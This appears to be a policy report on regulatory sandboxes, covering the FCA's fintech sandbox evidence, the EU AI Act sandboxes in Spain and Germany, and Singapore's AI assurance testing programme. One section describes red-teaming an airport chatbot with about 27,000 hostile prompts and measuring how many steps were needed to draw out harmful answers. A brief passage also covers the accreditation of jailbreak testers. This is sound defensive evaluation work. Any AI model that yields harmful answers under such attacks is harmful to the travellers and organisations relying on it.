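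The number of first-time investors rose by about 30%, and the share from the United States rose by 20 percentage points. Newcomers and foreigners have more trouble checking a British startup, so they have more reason to rely on the FCA's judgement. The figures for foreign investors are less convincing than they look, though. The British and non-British shares of the same deals should add up to 100%, so one can rise only if the other falls, but the estimates do not show this. Quarters without a deal probably count as zero in the estimates. If so, the American share would have risen just because firms were making deals more often.

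Firms whose chief executive had a legal or financial background gained less than half as much as the rest. The authors see this as evidence that advice matters, since these chief executives needed the case officer less. Certification could also explain it, because a chief executive who knows financial law may already reassure investors.

Funding rose too quickly after firms entered the sandbox to be explained by investors gradually discovering how good the firms were. The estimated gain was 16% in the first two quarters after entry, 14% when those quarters were excluded, and 4%, too small to distinguish from zero, when the whole first year was excluded. The paper concludes that the effect was strongest in the first two quarters, but the estimates are too imprecise to separate 16% from 14%. It is safer to say that most of the gain came within about a year.

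A burst of publicity would also bring money in quickly. According to a footnote in the study, publicity could help small and young firms most, if it makes investors aware of them. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt slow discovery as an explanation and some reason to think that advice helped, but its evidence does not easily separate the effect of certification from that of publicity.

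### What happens if every firm has a certificate

If a sandbox's advice saves one firm £50,000 in legal fees, expanding the sandbox can save the next firm as much, provided the regulator hires enough case officers. But expansion would probably make a certificate less valuable to each firm, because it is valuable partly because other firms do not have one.

Suppose 100 startups look identical to investors, but 50 will be worth £2 million each and the other 50 nothing. Investors therefore value each startup at £1 million. A regulator then certifies ten of the good ones. Investors now value those ten at £2 million each and the other 90, of which only 40 are good, at about £890,000 each. The certified firms have gained £10 million in total and the others have lost £10 million. A comparison of the two groups would show a gap of about £1.1 million per firm, even though their total value has not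 changed. If the regulator certified all 100, investors would learn nothing from the certificate and would value every firm at £1 million again.

Certification can still help start companies that would otherwise go unfunded. If each startup in the example needs £1.2 million to launch, investors who value it at £1 million will not fund it. A regulator that correctly identifies ten good firms gets ten companies started, and it could do the same for all 50. The regulator can therefore certify more firms as long as it can recognise bad ones and keeps turning them down.

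*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) quotes a Deloitte report in which the FCA stresses that it does not "pick winners". The firms Deloitte interviewed nevertheless found that acceptance into the sandbox gave them more credibility with both investors and customers. Investors may see acceptance as more of an endorsement than the FCA intends.

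The advice would probably be less useful to AI safety startups than to financial firms, because few of the startups need a regulator's permission to operate. A certificate could be more useful to them than to financial firms, because buyers find AI assurance hard to judge. But financial regulators have long experience of judging financial firms, and no regulator has similar experience with companies that test whether a model is deceiving its makers. A certificate from an inexperienced regulator might attract money to the wrong companies.

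### The study that found no gain

Hellmann and colleagues also studied the first five cohorts. They tested whether sandbox firms did better than similar firms outside, which could happen because better firms apply or because the FCA selects them. They separately tested whether firms did better after entering the sandbox than before, which is closer to measuring the sandbox's effect.

Each sandbox startup was paired with a company of the same industry and founding year, chosen at random from a database of high-growth firms. Sandbox firms had about twice as many employees as the others and were about 4.6 percentage points more likely to raise money in any quarter. But they were already ahead before they entered, raising money in 19.6% of quarters before entry and 16.2% afterwards, compared with 12.8% for the firms outside. After adjustment for industry and date, there was no significant change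 after entry. Comparing only sandbox firms that entered at different times, as Cornelli and colleagues had done, gave similar results.

| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms in the funding analysis | 56 | 38 |
| Matched firms outside the sandbox | 158 | 38 |
| Period | 2014 to mid-2019 | Up to three years before and after entry |
| Change in the quarterly chance of raising money | Up 3.1 to 3.3 points | Down 0.9 to 1.4 points, not significant |
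| How the authors treat age and location | Let them alter the effect of entry | Adjust for them separately |

Hellmann and colleagues studied only 38 sandbox firms, too few to rule out an effect on the chance of raising money. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about eight percentage points to a rise of about six. That range includes the three-point rise found by Cornelli and colleagues, so the two studies disagree less on this outcome than their conclusions suggest.

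The 15% figure is less secure. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that the difference in results may come partly from the choice in the last row of the table. In the working paper, Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, its location and the sex of its chief executive. The 15% comes from the coefficient on entry alone, which in such a regression is the effect on a firm for which all these variables equal zero. Here that is a firm outside London, run by a woman and founded in 2019, the last year of the data. Few of the 56 firms can have fitted that description. Cornelli and colleagues could have avoided the problem by measuring each variable from its average, but they do not mention doing so.

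Treating the result as a percentage is also problematic. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of the quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the authors added one to every amount before taking logs. This makes the result depend on the unit of measurement. A firm that goes from raising nothing to raising $1 million rises by 0.69 on this scale if amounts are in millions of dollars, and by 13.8 if they are in dollars. Neither number is a percentage increase, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

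The $700,000 figure is 15% of an average of $4.7 million, but the working paper's figures for that average are inconsistent. An average of $4.7 million across all 908 quarterly observations implies that the firms raised about $4.3 billion in total. However, the paper's chart of their cumulative funding covers most of the period, and its scale stops at $40 million. The largest amount in the data is $387 million, while the largest logged value corresponds to an amount of 3.87. This looks like a units error of a factor of 100. If the smaller amounts are correct, the same calculation gives $7,000.

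Other methods of matching sandbox firms with outside firms gave lower estimates, between 3% and 6% on the same scale, which were still statistically significant. A modest gain in funding seems more likely than none, but a government should not use 15% or $700,000 in a cost-benefit calculation.

### Why 71% still active is not a result

In November 2026 the FCA stated that about 71% of past participants were still active. Whether that is a good record depends on how many similar firms outside the sandbox were still active. If 50% were, the sandbox might have helped many companies survive. If 71% were, it probably made no difference, and if 80% were, it might have done harm.

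The figure also combines firms that entered at very different times. If 8% of firms closed every year, 92% of those that entered a year ago would still be open, but only 43% of those that entered ten years ago. The FCA could then raise its overall survival rate just by admitting more firms. Large banks that took part would also raise the rate, since they were in little danger of closing. A company can also remain active long after abandoning the product it tested.

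A fair evaluation compares each startup that enters the sandbox with firms that were still operating on the date it entered. A startup that enters at age three has already survived for three years. If an evaluator compared it with every startup founded in the same year, including those that failed within months, the sandbox would seem to protect firms even if it did nothing.

The survival result in the Cornelli and colleagues article is better evidence than the 71% figure because it compares participants with other firms. It may still partly reflect selection, since a firm with a well-developed testing plan is probably better managed than most. Firms that applied and narrowly missed a place would be a better comparison group. The FCA may already hold the records needed to identify them, as it had received 457 applications by the end of 2023 that did not lead to acceptance.

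Patents are hard to interpret too. A firm that has just raised money can more easily afford to file for a patent, even on an invention it made before entering the sandbox. Patent counts also do not show whether the firm changed the problems it was working on.

### Whether the public gains

Hilary Allen, an American law professor who published an article on regulatory sandboxes in 2019, argues that any gains to participating firms, such as help raising money and staying open, do not show that the public is better off or that regulation has improved. A lender, for instance, might attract investors because it has found a profitable way to overcharge people who do not understand their loans. In a study of fundraising, that lender would count as a success. A place in the sandbox could make the harm worse if customers took it as a sign that the FCA had approved the product.

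Cornelli and colleagues largely accept this point. They write that their results do not necessarily mean sandboxes are good for society as a whole, and that it was too early to measure effects on consumers or financial stability. They also note that levies on regulated firms help pay for the FCA's sandbox, so some companies may be paying for advice to their future rivals.

A sandbox is also meant to teach the regulator. In early 2026 the FCA chose four of 20 applicants, including the payments company Revolut, to test stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the pound. The four firms were to try out the FCA's proposed rules before it settled the final ones. If a test shows that customers misunderstand a required warning, the FCA can rewrite the warning before every issuer has to use it, which would benefit the public even if all four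 firms failed.

An arrangement the regulator makes with one firm can also help others. Hellmann and colleagues give an example from crowdfunding, where many small investors buy shares online. The first regulated platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same arrangement. Hellmann and colleagues looked for such benefits across 23 industries. When a firm entered the sandbox, more new companies started in its industry two to three quarters later, and more firms outside the sandbox raised money after four quarters.

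This is some evidence against the idea that a certificate only moves money from one firm to another. If this finding is right, the comparison firms in both studies may also have benefited from the sandbox, which would make the effect on participants look too small. But with nine quarters tested for each of the two outcomes, one or two of the significant results could be due to chance. The sandbox may also have attracted firms from industries that were about to grow anyway.

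The reply shows how a sandbox could improve regulation, but Allen can fairly ask whether it has. More startups and investment may help or harm customers. A convincing answer would need examples of rules that the FCA changed because of a test, and a comparison of complaints and losses between customers of sandbox products and customers of similar products that were never in a sandbox.

A House of Lords committee launched an inquiry into regulatory sandboxes in 2026. According to Mondaq's *Financial Services Regulation Committee Launches Inquiry Into Regulatory Sandboxes*, it asked whether anyone had sufficiently assessed their long-term impact, whether they offered value for money, and how they affected firms that did not take part. It invited evidence until 23 October, including from firms that had never been in a sandbox.

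## What AI regulatory sandboxes have delivered so far

AI sandboxes have mostly produced written guidance. Nobody appears to have compared the companies that entered one with similar companies outside, as economists did for the FCA's sandbox. Most of the evidence comes from officials' own accounts of small pilots, which describe what participants received and what went wrong, but not what the companies would have done without the sandbox.

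The European Union is running the largest experiment with AI sandboxes. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every member state to set up at least one or take part in a shared one.

### What a company gets under the AI Act

The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Before selling one, a company must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, human oversight and cyber security. Some companies can do this themselves, while others need an outside assessor called a notified body. Articles 57 to 59 of the Act create sandboxes meant to help companies prepare.

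Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, divide the process into 29 activities. In outline, it works like this:

1. The company applies with a system that it has not yet put on the market or has substantially changed.
2. The company and the national authority agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out what they will do and for how long.
3. The company develops, trains or tests the system, and the authority explains what the law will require of it. The plan can include trials with real users.
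4. If officials find a significant risk that nobody can reduce, they can stop the work. They must then tell the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for enforcing parts of the Act.
5. The authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and the lessons.

Small firms, including startups, take part free of charge. The Commission's draft rules of December 2025 let authorities recover costs from larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

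Companies get less legal protection than the word "sandbox" might suggest:

| Issue | What the company gets | What it still faces |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | No fines under the AI Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith | A possible finding that it broke the law |
| Harm to other people | No special protection | Claims for damages under EU and national law |
| Personal data | Limited permission to reuse data for certain systems that serve the public interest | Strict conditions on that reuse, and data protection law for everything else |
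| Proof of compliance | An exit report that assessors must take into account | The full conformity assessment |

The EU AI Act does not clearly state whether its rules apply inside a sandbox. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, argues that they do, since companies would hardly need protection from fines under rules that did not apply to them. Buscemi and colleagues write that authorities may sometimes grant temporary exemptions, such as from logging duties, but they call their understanding of the law provisional. Ahern's reading seems better, and a startup would be unwise to plan on an exemption.

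Notified bodies and the authorities that police the market must count the exit report in a company's favour and speed up their checks "to a reasonable extent". But a notified body remains independent and can still reject the system. Companies that follow the EU's official technical standards will get a stronger benefit, a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume they comply unless evidence shows otherwise. The exit report may be worth least to companies that assess their own systems, because they have no outside assessment to speed up, though it could still help them in a later inspection.

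Some legal scholars want the exit report to carry a presumption of conformity too, so that companies do not have to prove the same things twice. Ahern reports a concern that customers may take time in a sandbox as proof of safety. An exit report's value as evidence of safety depends on what the authority tested, and in one of the two completed European pilots the authority did no testing.

### Later deadlines and late rules

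Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to get their sandboxes running. Six days before that deadline, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect and extended it to 2 August 2027. The amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

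The delay weakens the case for entering a sandbox soon. A startup that sells hiring software has few duties under the Act before December 2027, so protection from fines is worth little to it until then. Investors and customers may also see compliance as less urgent. But a company that enters early has more time to change its product.

The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to run an EU-wide sandbox, with priority for startups and other smaller companies. Lewis Silkin notes that it would cover the systems described in Article 75(1) of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), these are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model that the same provider, or another company in its group, developed. Most startups build on somebody else's model, so the priority may help few of them.

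Article 58 requires the Commission to set common rules on who can enter a sandbox, how they apply and leave, and on what terms they take part. The Commission adopted these rules as Implementing Regulation 2026/2487 on 10 November 2026, according to *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), an entry in Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law. That was more than three months after the original deadline for opening the sandboxes and less than nine months before the new one. Small firms and startups will not pay for support from national authorities, according to Newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek news report.

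### Spain's sandbox

Spain moved first, launching its pilot project in June 2022 (ESMARTCITY, 2022), but the government did not choose any participants until April 2025. It had already capped admission at 12 high-risk systems, according to the law firm ECIJA (2024). It received 44 applications and filled all 12 places.

*El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2025) lists the systems in Spain's AI sandbox, including a tool for scoring borrowers, facial recognition for crowds, software that ranks applicants on a job site, and an automated telephone service that monitors patients. Airbus entered an assistant that answers workers' questions about operating instructions.

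The participants first received training and advice on their duties under the Act. They then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally had them checked for compliance. At the closing event on 12 June 2026, officials gave diplomas for 11 systems. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026) puts the cost at about €4.3 million. It does not explain why the twelfth system did not finish, or describe what any company changed.

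That is roughly €390,000 for each system that finished, which is poor value if the only benefit was advice to 11 companies. But the project also produced technical guides to the high-risk requirements, which any company can use. Spain's AI supervisory agency published guides in December 2025, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026). If the guides saved each company €5,000 in legal fees (an invented figure), 860 companies would have to benefit to cover the project's whole cost.

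Officials could have written guides without running a sandbox, so the guides count in the sandbox's favor only to the extent that it improved them. The ministry says the companies' experience enriched the guides. Publishing the early drafts would let outsiders see what officials changed in response to the companies' problems, for example whether they revised a requirement that nobody could meet as first explained. The guides are a stopgap, because companies will probably turn to the EU's technical standards once those are ready.

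Changes in the law have made some of the sandbox work less useful. Spain placed the Airbus assistant in the machinery category, and the Omnibus has since taken AI in machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* adds that a system used only to assist users, with no safety function, no longer counts as a safety component. The assistant may therefore not be high-risk at all. Airbus may still have learned something useful, but a similar company would have less reason to do the same work today.

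It is unclear how many small firms took part. In 2025 the ministry expected up to 18 small or medium-sized companies and six startups at the first meeting. In 2026 it gave the same numbers for the companies that submitted the 44 applications. Airbus and Adevinta, the owner of the job site, could have afforded compliance without free advice.

### Germany's simulated sandbox

Germany tried out the process before it had a legal sandbox. The Bundesnetzagentur, a federal regulator, ran a seven-month project from May 2025 with the federal data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse. Two medical-device companies took part in a simulated sandbox for about five months. No technical testing took place, according to the partners' final report, *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*. Both products were at an early stage, and neither company had test data it could legally use.

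The companies received exit reports with recommendations and a roadmap. Much of the discussion was about how the AI Act overlaps with the EU's laws on medical devices and data protection. A small company could easily follow one of these laws in a way that causes problems under another, so it helps to have several authorities discuss them together. The companies also learned which authority was responsible for what, and the organisers consider this an important practical benefit.

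Having failed to test anything, the organisers recommend that authorities check for usable data before admitting a company. They also want applicants to have software that is ready to test but can still be changed. Ahern similarly doubts that a sandbox suits early research, and cites OECD advice that sandboxes work best for technology close to the market. The German organisers are more open to earlier projects, since legal advice is easiest to follow before a company has built the product. Both views make sense if sandboxes offer separate stages, with legal advice early on and technical tests later.

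The organisers also propose admitting only companies facing a legal question that holds back innovation, matters to other companies and cannot be settled by asking a lawyer. This would exclude many companies that only want free legal help, reducing the risk of spending public money on advice they would have bought anyway.

The project involved two companies and no tests, so it cannot support the report's conclusion that AI sandboxes are effective if authorities choose cases carefully and run the process well. The research centre that prepared the report also receives support from the Hessian ministry that helped run the project. The report's practical advice is more convincing than its conclusion, because much of it follows from problems that the organisers openly describe.

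### Schemes that offer computing power, published advice or legal relief

The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, run in partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, gives financial firms computing power, data and technical help for AI experiments. The FCA chose 23 firms from 132 applicants. Computing power is easier to value than regulatory advice, because a firm can look up the price of renting the same machines. If the firm would have rented them anyway, the sandbox saved it money without changing what it built. The 109 unsuccessful applicants could serve as a comparison group, like unsuccessful applicants to the FCA's main sandbox.

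The UK's medicines regulator runs the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox for medical devices that use AI. In December 2024 it announced five technologies for its pilot, including a service from Newton's Tree that monitors AI systems in hospitals for declining performance. A system that passed its original tests can make more mistakes in a hospital whose patients differ from those in the developer's data. The Airlock gave the company a chance to work out with the regulator what evidence such monitoring should produce. The regulator could then ask other companies for the same evidence.

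Norway's data protection authority has offered free guidance on AI projects through its sandbox since 2021 and publishes its conclusions. In one early case, the labour and welfare agency wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave, to help staff decide who needed a meeting. The authority and the agency concluded that the law allowed staff to use such predictions, but were less sure that it allowed the agency to train the system on personal data from past cases. The sandbox did not remove that doubt, but it gave lawmakers a specific gap in the law to consider.

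Some American states go further and waive some rules. Utah's AI office made its first agreement with ElizaChat, a company developing a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system would renew some routine prescriptions, with doctors checking its decisions at first. A Texas law that took effect the same month lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months with relief from some state rules. Such relief can change what a company does, because Doctronic could not lawfully have offered the same service without it. Finding out whether patients benefit would require comparing the system's errors and delays with those of ordinary prescribing.

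In October 2025 the UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would relax chosen rules for supervised trials in several parts of the economy. The EU model, by contrast, mostly helps companies follow rules that remain in force. The UK government asked for evidence on whether to run the lab centrally or through existing regulators.

### How many participants are AI safety companies

None of the 12 systems chosen in Spain checks or secures other AI systems. The closest, from Loradix, uses AI to protect data flowing to and from equipment on the electricity network, and would count only under a definition of AI safety that includes AI-driven cyber defence. Both German companies were developing medical devices, so neither qualifies. ElizaChat and Doctronic also apply AI rather than check or secure it. One of the five technologies in the first Airlock group, Newton's Tree, is a clear example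 of AI assurance.

| Scheme | Chosen participants | Check or secure AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's AI sandbox | 12 systems | 0 |
| German pilot | 2 companies | 0 |
| AI Airlock, first group | 5 technologies | 1 |

These small groups do not represent every AI sandbox, but a similar pattern is likely elsewhere because the AI Act's sandboxes are for companies whose own AI systems face difficult rules. Few AI safety startups have such systems.

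A sandbox can still make AI safer without admitting any AI safety companies. If Spain's advisers persuaded the maker of the credit-scoring tool to remove a bias against some borrowers, the public benefited in a way that a count of safety startups would not show. Better documentation alone would make the tool more compliant but not fairer, so to claim such a benefit, the ministry would need to publish the error rates for different groups of borrowers before and after the sandbox.

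AI assurance companies may get more from sandboxes as suppliers. Buscemi and colleagues distinguish a basic sandbox, in which officials give legal guidance, from an extended one that adds technical tests, such as for bias and security. They expect authorities that run the extended kind to hire technical staff or pay independent evaluators, possibly including private firms. Article 58 also calls for sandboxes to help develop tools for testing AI systems. An authority could therefore pay a young testing company to examine ten products, giving the company revenue and experience with real systems.

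Free sandboxes could also take business from the same companies. Ahern points out that some firms already sell private sandboxes, where a developer can test a system without showing it to a regulator. If a public sandbox offers a free bias test, a startup that charges for one may lose customers. The authority could avoid this by buying the test from the startup, but it would then have to choose between competing suppliers, and the one it chose might gain an advantage with other customers.

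### Do regulators learn enough, and will companies come?

One argument officials make for AI sandboxes is that regulators learn from them. Norway found a specific gap in the law, the German organisers improved their plans, and Spain published guides. Utah lawmakers passed rules for mental-health chatbots in March 2025, after the state's AI office had studied the subject. The office had opened only in July 2024, so the rules probably drew more on its research and consultations than on results from a completed trial.

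It is harder to show that a sandbox changed the rules for AI itself. The Omnibus reduced some of the overlaps between laws that the German pilot found to be a central problem, but the Commission had proposed it in 2025, before the German report appeared in April 2026. The Spanish government connects its sandbox to a national AI bill that it approved in May 2026, but the provisions it mentions cover who may create further sandboxes and which authorities must join them. The German organisers say they do not yet know how to get lessons back to lawmakers. Supervisors often work at a lower level of government than lawmakers, as with the AI Act, which is written at EU level.

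Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, worries mainly that the authorities may lack the capacity to run the European sandboxes, that they may give companies conflicting advice, and that companies may not want to enter.

The Spanish figures support the worry about capacity. If all 27 member states ran a sandbox of the same size and cost, they would spend about €116 million to help roughly 300 systems. Each authority needs people who understand software, product safety, data protection and fundamental rights, and it competes for some of them with companies that pay far more. A small sandbox can help many more companies by publishing guides, but only with problems the companies share.

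Governments were slow to prepare. In June 2025, Ahern found that Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were actively preparing one and four had announced firm intentions. Another 16 had published no detailed plans. The count leaves out one EU member, Greece. Germany was among the 16 even though its pilot had begun the month before, so the count is a better measure of what governments had announced than of what they were doing. By Ahern's lists, eight of the ten countries furthest ahead had already run a sandbox for financial technology, compared with about half of the 16. This may be because regulators learn how to run sandboxes by running them, or because some governments are keener on new technology.

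Conflicting advice is a more serious worry than it would be in a purely national scheme, because a company that meets the AI Act's requirements in one member state can sell throughout the EU. If one authority reads a requirement loosely, companies may choose its sandbox and use its advice to defend a weak product elsewhere. At least one French company applied to the Spanish sandbox, though perhaps only because Spain opened first. The Commission's new regulation should make the procedures more alike, but it cannot ensure that officials in 27 countries answer a new technical question the same way. They will need to share their answers to do that.

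Ahern lists several reasons for companies to stay away from sandboxes. They may have to show trade secrets to officials who also advise their competitors, and the officials may find faults that the companies would rather fix quietly. Participants can still face claims for damages, and they leave without a certificate. Large companies can instead pay their own lawyers and testers, and small ones can send simple questions to the AI Office's help desk. The German organisers confirm that confidentiality was very important to their two participants, but could not say how an authority should use what it learns from one company to help others without giving away an advantage.

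Demand in Spain was nevertheless high, with almost four applications for every place. This is good evidence that a free sandbox can attract companies, at least when it is the first of its kind and a legal deadline is close. The applicants expected the high-risk duties to begin in August 2026. Spain's next call for applications will be a better test of demand, because the novelty has worn off and the deadline has moved.

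The EU is also encouraging sandboxes for other technologies. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a recommendation on how national governments should run them. Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) describes the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on the common principles in December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). These principles allow sandboxes to include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, but the recommendation is not binding and cannot add exemptions to the AI Act.

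## Testing programmes for companies that check AI systems

Companies that test AI need a regulator's advice less than they need customers who will let them examine a working system. A public body can help by pairing a testing company with an organisation that already uses AI. The tester gets access to the organisation's system, a possible customer and a published example to show other buyers, and the organisation gets an outside check of it.

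Singapore's testing programme began in February 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Pilot. In July 2025 it became a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, runs it with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA owns. Participants get no relief from any law, so Sentinella and Casovan (2025), in *Global AI Sandboxes*, class it as an "innovation sandbox", in which a government gives material support to people trying out new AI systems.

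### How the pairing works

The pilot matched 17 organisations with 16 testing companies, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. They came from Singapore and eight other places, and the applications served ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve of the 17 applications were for an organisation's own staff, and the other five were for people outside it.

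The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or used the application, and the application had to be in use or close to it. Testers examined the whole application, such as a bank's chatbot with its filters and documents, not just the language model inside it. The AI Verify Foundation matched some testers with applications, but other pairs had already formed on their own and might have run the test without the programme.

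Organisations can apply to the sandbox at any time. The AI Verify Foundation introduces them to testers, the two sides agree terms, and they have three months to finish the test and write a case study. Each application must add something to what the organisers already know, such as a new type of risk.

By May 2026 the pilot and the sandbox had together covered 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). The pilot covered 17 in its first four months, and the other 13 were added over about a year. The foundation's website still gave a total of 30 in December, though it may have been out of date. Organisations may have become less interested, or the requirement to add something new may have excluded many of them.

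### Inside two of the tests

AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a consulting company, tested a tool built by Changi General Hospital in Singapore. The tool uses a language model to read reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples. It picks out eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up according to American guidelines.

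The hospital's team took about 100 anonymised reports and worked with medical experts to record the correct facts and recommendation for each. SoftServe compared the tool's answers with theirs. It also turned the guidelines into code to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts the tool had extracted.

Checking the facts separately caught errors that a test of the recommendations alone would have missed. The tool sometimes got a fact wrong and still made the right recommendation, because different findings can lead to the same advice. Those errors could lead to the wrong advice for another patient.

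The test also had faults. SoftServe's code did not cover some unusual cases. The case study reports that extracting facts one at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting them all at once, but the facts extracted one at a time were the answer key, so the comparison was almost certain to favour that method.

A hundred reports is also a small sample for a medical tool. Even if the tool made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could be as high as 3%, since a tool with that rate would have about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out an error rate above 0.3% with the same confidence would take about 1,000 reports without a mistake. The partners acknowledged that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real cases.

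The operator of Changi Airport worked with two startups to test AskMax, its chatbot for travellers. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes both tests:

| | Hospital and SoftServe | Airport and PRISM Eval | Airport and Guardrails AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks tested | Wrong facts or recommendations | Harmful answers in six categories, such as hate and illegal activity | Invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals |
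| Test material | About 100 reports | About 27,000 hostile prompts | About 100 simulated conversations per topic |
| Scoring | Computer code and experts' answers | A language model, on a scale from −2 to +4 | Three automated judges, with people checking a sample |
| Reported effort | About 30 hours | About 50 hours on each side, plus a week's work by the chatbot's developer | None given |

PRISM Eval counted an answer as a failure if it scored 3 or more. It also measured the average number of steps needed to get a bad answer from the chatbot. But there is no agreed number of steps that makes a public chatbot robust enough, so the partners had to judge the result against internal expectations. Another airport could get the same result and reach a different conclusion.

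### Who pays

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation offer free advice and introductions, but they do not carry out the tests. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the foundation's guide for applicants, implies that some testers had worked for free and warns that they may want to charge next time. When the foundation wrote the guide, it and IMDA were working towards paying part of the testers' fees, with preference for tests done in Singapore.

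A startup that works for free bears the cost of the test in the hope of winning a customer. If a test took 50 hours at a cost of £100 an hour, and a later contract would bring a profit of £20,000, one free test in four would have to lead to a contract for the startup to break even (the hours are real, but the other figures are invented). A large firm such as PwC, which also took part, can afford to wait longer for contracts than a company with five employees.

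Free tests may also discourage customers from paying for testing, because an organisation that can get a different tester through the sandbox each year has less reason to hire one. A public subsidy that covered most of the cost of the first test and less of the second would show whether the customer valued the work enough to pay more for it.

### What a successful pairing proves

Each completed pairing shows that an outside company could test the application. But most testers in the pilot used their own software, and the AI Verify Foundation reports that it was difficult to install inside the other organisation's network in the time available. Some testers instead connected to the application from outside or asked for anonymised data.

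It is hard to tell whether the tests found serious faults, because the results stay confidential between the tester and the organisation. Regulators see them only if one of the partners asks. The published case studies cover the design of the test, the difficulties and the effort involved. Confidentiality probably helps with recruitment, since few banks would volunteer if the public could read about their chatbot's mistakes. But a buyer who reads the case studies cannot tell a tester that found 20 faults from one that missed them. The foundation could publish how many serious faults the tests found in total, and how many the organisations fixed, without naming anyone.

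Three organisations from the pilot returned with new applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium*. They were Changi General Hospital and two technology companies, NCS and Fourtitude. All three changed testers. Their return suggests that they valued outside testing, but it does not show that they would pay the first tester again. They might have hired that tester privately, or needed different skills for a different product.

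At least six of the eight testers in the second group had also been in the pilot. They already knew what the programme required and what they got from it, so their return is better evidence of its value than a favourable quotation on the foundation's website, though some may have come back for the publicity.

The foundation's headline totals count applications, sectors and places, but not contracts. The foundation could ask each tester a year later whether its partner had paid for more work. It could then compare testers with applicants it rejected only because their applications offered nothing new.

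One test offers weak evidence that pairing can change what a startup builds. PRISM Eval had designed the version of its tool used at the airport mainly to test language models on their own. The partners concluded that future tests of complete chatbots would need more techniques suited to each application. If PRISM Eval changed its tool as a result, access to a real chatbot contributed to that change, though the company might have learned the same thing from other customers.

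The scheme does little for the kinds of testing with the strongest case for public support, such as tests for loss of control. The organisations in the pilot were most interested in accuracy, compliance with rules, and harmful content, and the scheme does not fund or arrange tests of the underlying models.

### Lessons and standards

The pilot report draws four lessons:

- Decide which risks matter for the application before designing tests.
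- Expect to create test data, because nobody has a suitable set ready.
- Check the steps inside an application as well as its final answers.
- Use language models to judge answers, but check their judgements against people's.

Participants found the first lesson hard to apply, though it sounds obvious. They rarely used standard sets of test questions, except to check public applications for harmful content. The fourth lesson also takes work. At the airport, Guardrails AI needed three or four rounds of adjustment before its automated judges matched the airport's preferences closely enough.

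IMDA has since published two testing guides. The first, in January 2026, covers applications built on language models. The second, in October, covers AI agents, which can use tools and take actions for a user. It tells testers to examine the steps an agent took as well as whether it reached the right result. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* reports that the October guide draws on the sandbox, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies. It is therefore difficult to say how much of the guide depended on the sandbox.

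Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, it builds on the sandbox and on IMDA's earlier testing guides. The standard is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* records that participants in the pilot had asked for this, wanting two testers of the same system to reach the same result. A standard that achieved this could help testing companies and buyers everywhere, including those outside the scheme.

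### Who checks the checkers

Participants also asked for a way to recognise competent testers. In May 2026 Singapore announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, and in October the foundation accredited its first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only particular kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

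Some of the firms say that quality varies. Alex Leung, a co-founder of Vulcan, told The Straits Times (*New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026) that many testers may simply run publicly available questions and generic attacks against a client's system. He has an interest in making his competitors look careless, but the problem is plausible, because a generic attack may never reach the customer records or payment tools that make a particular chatbot dangerous.

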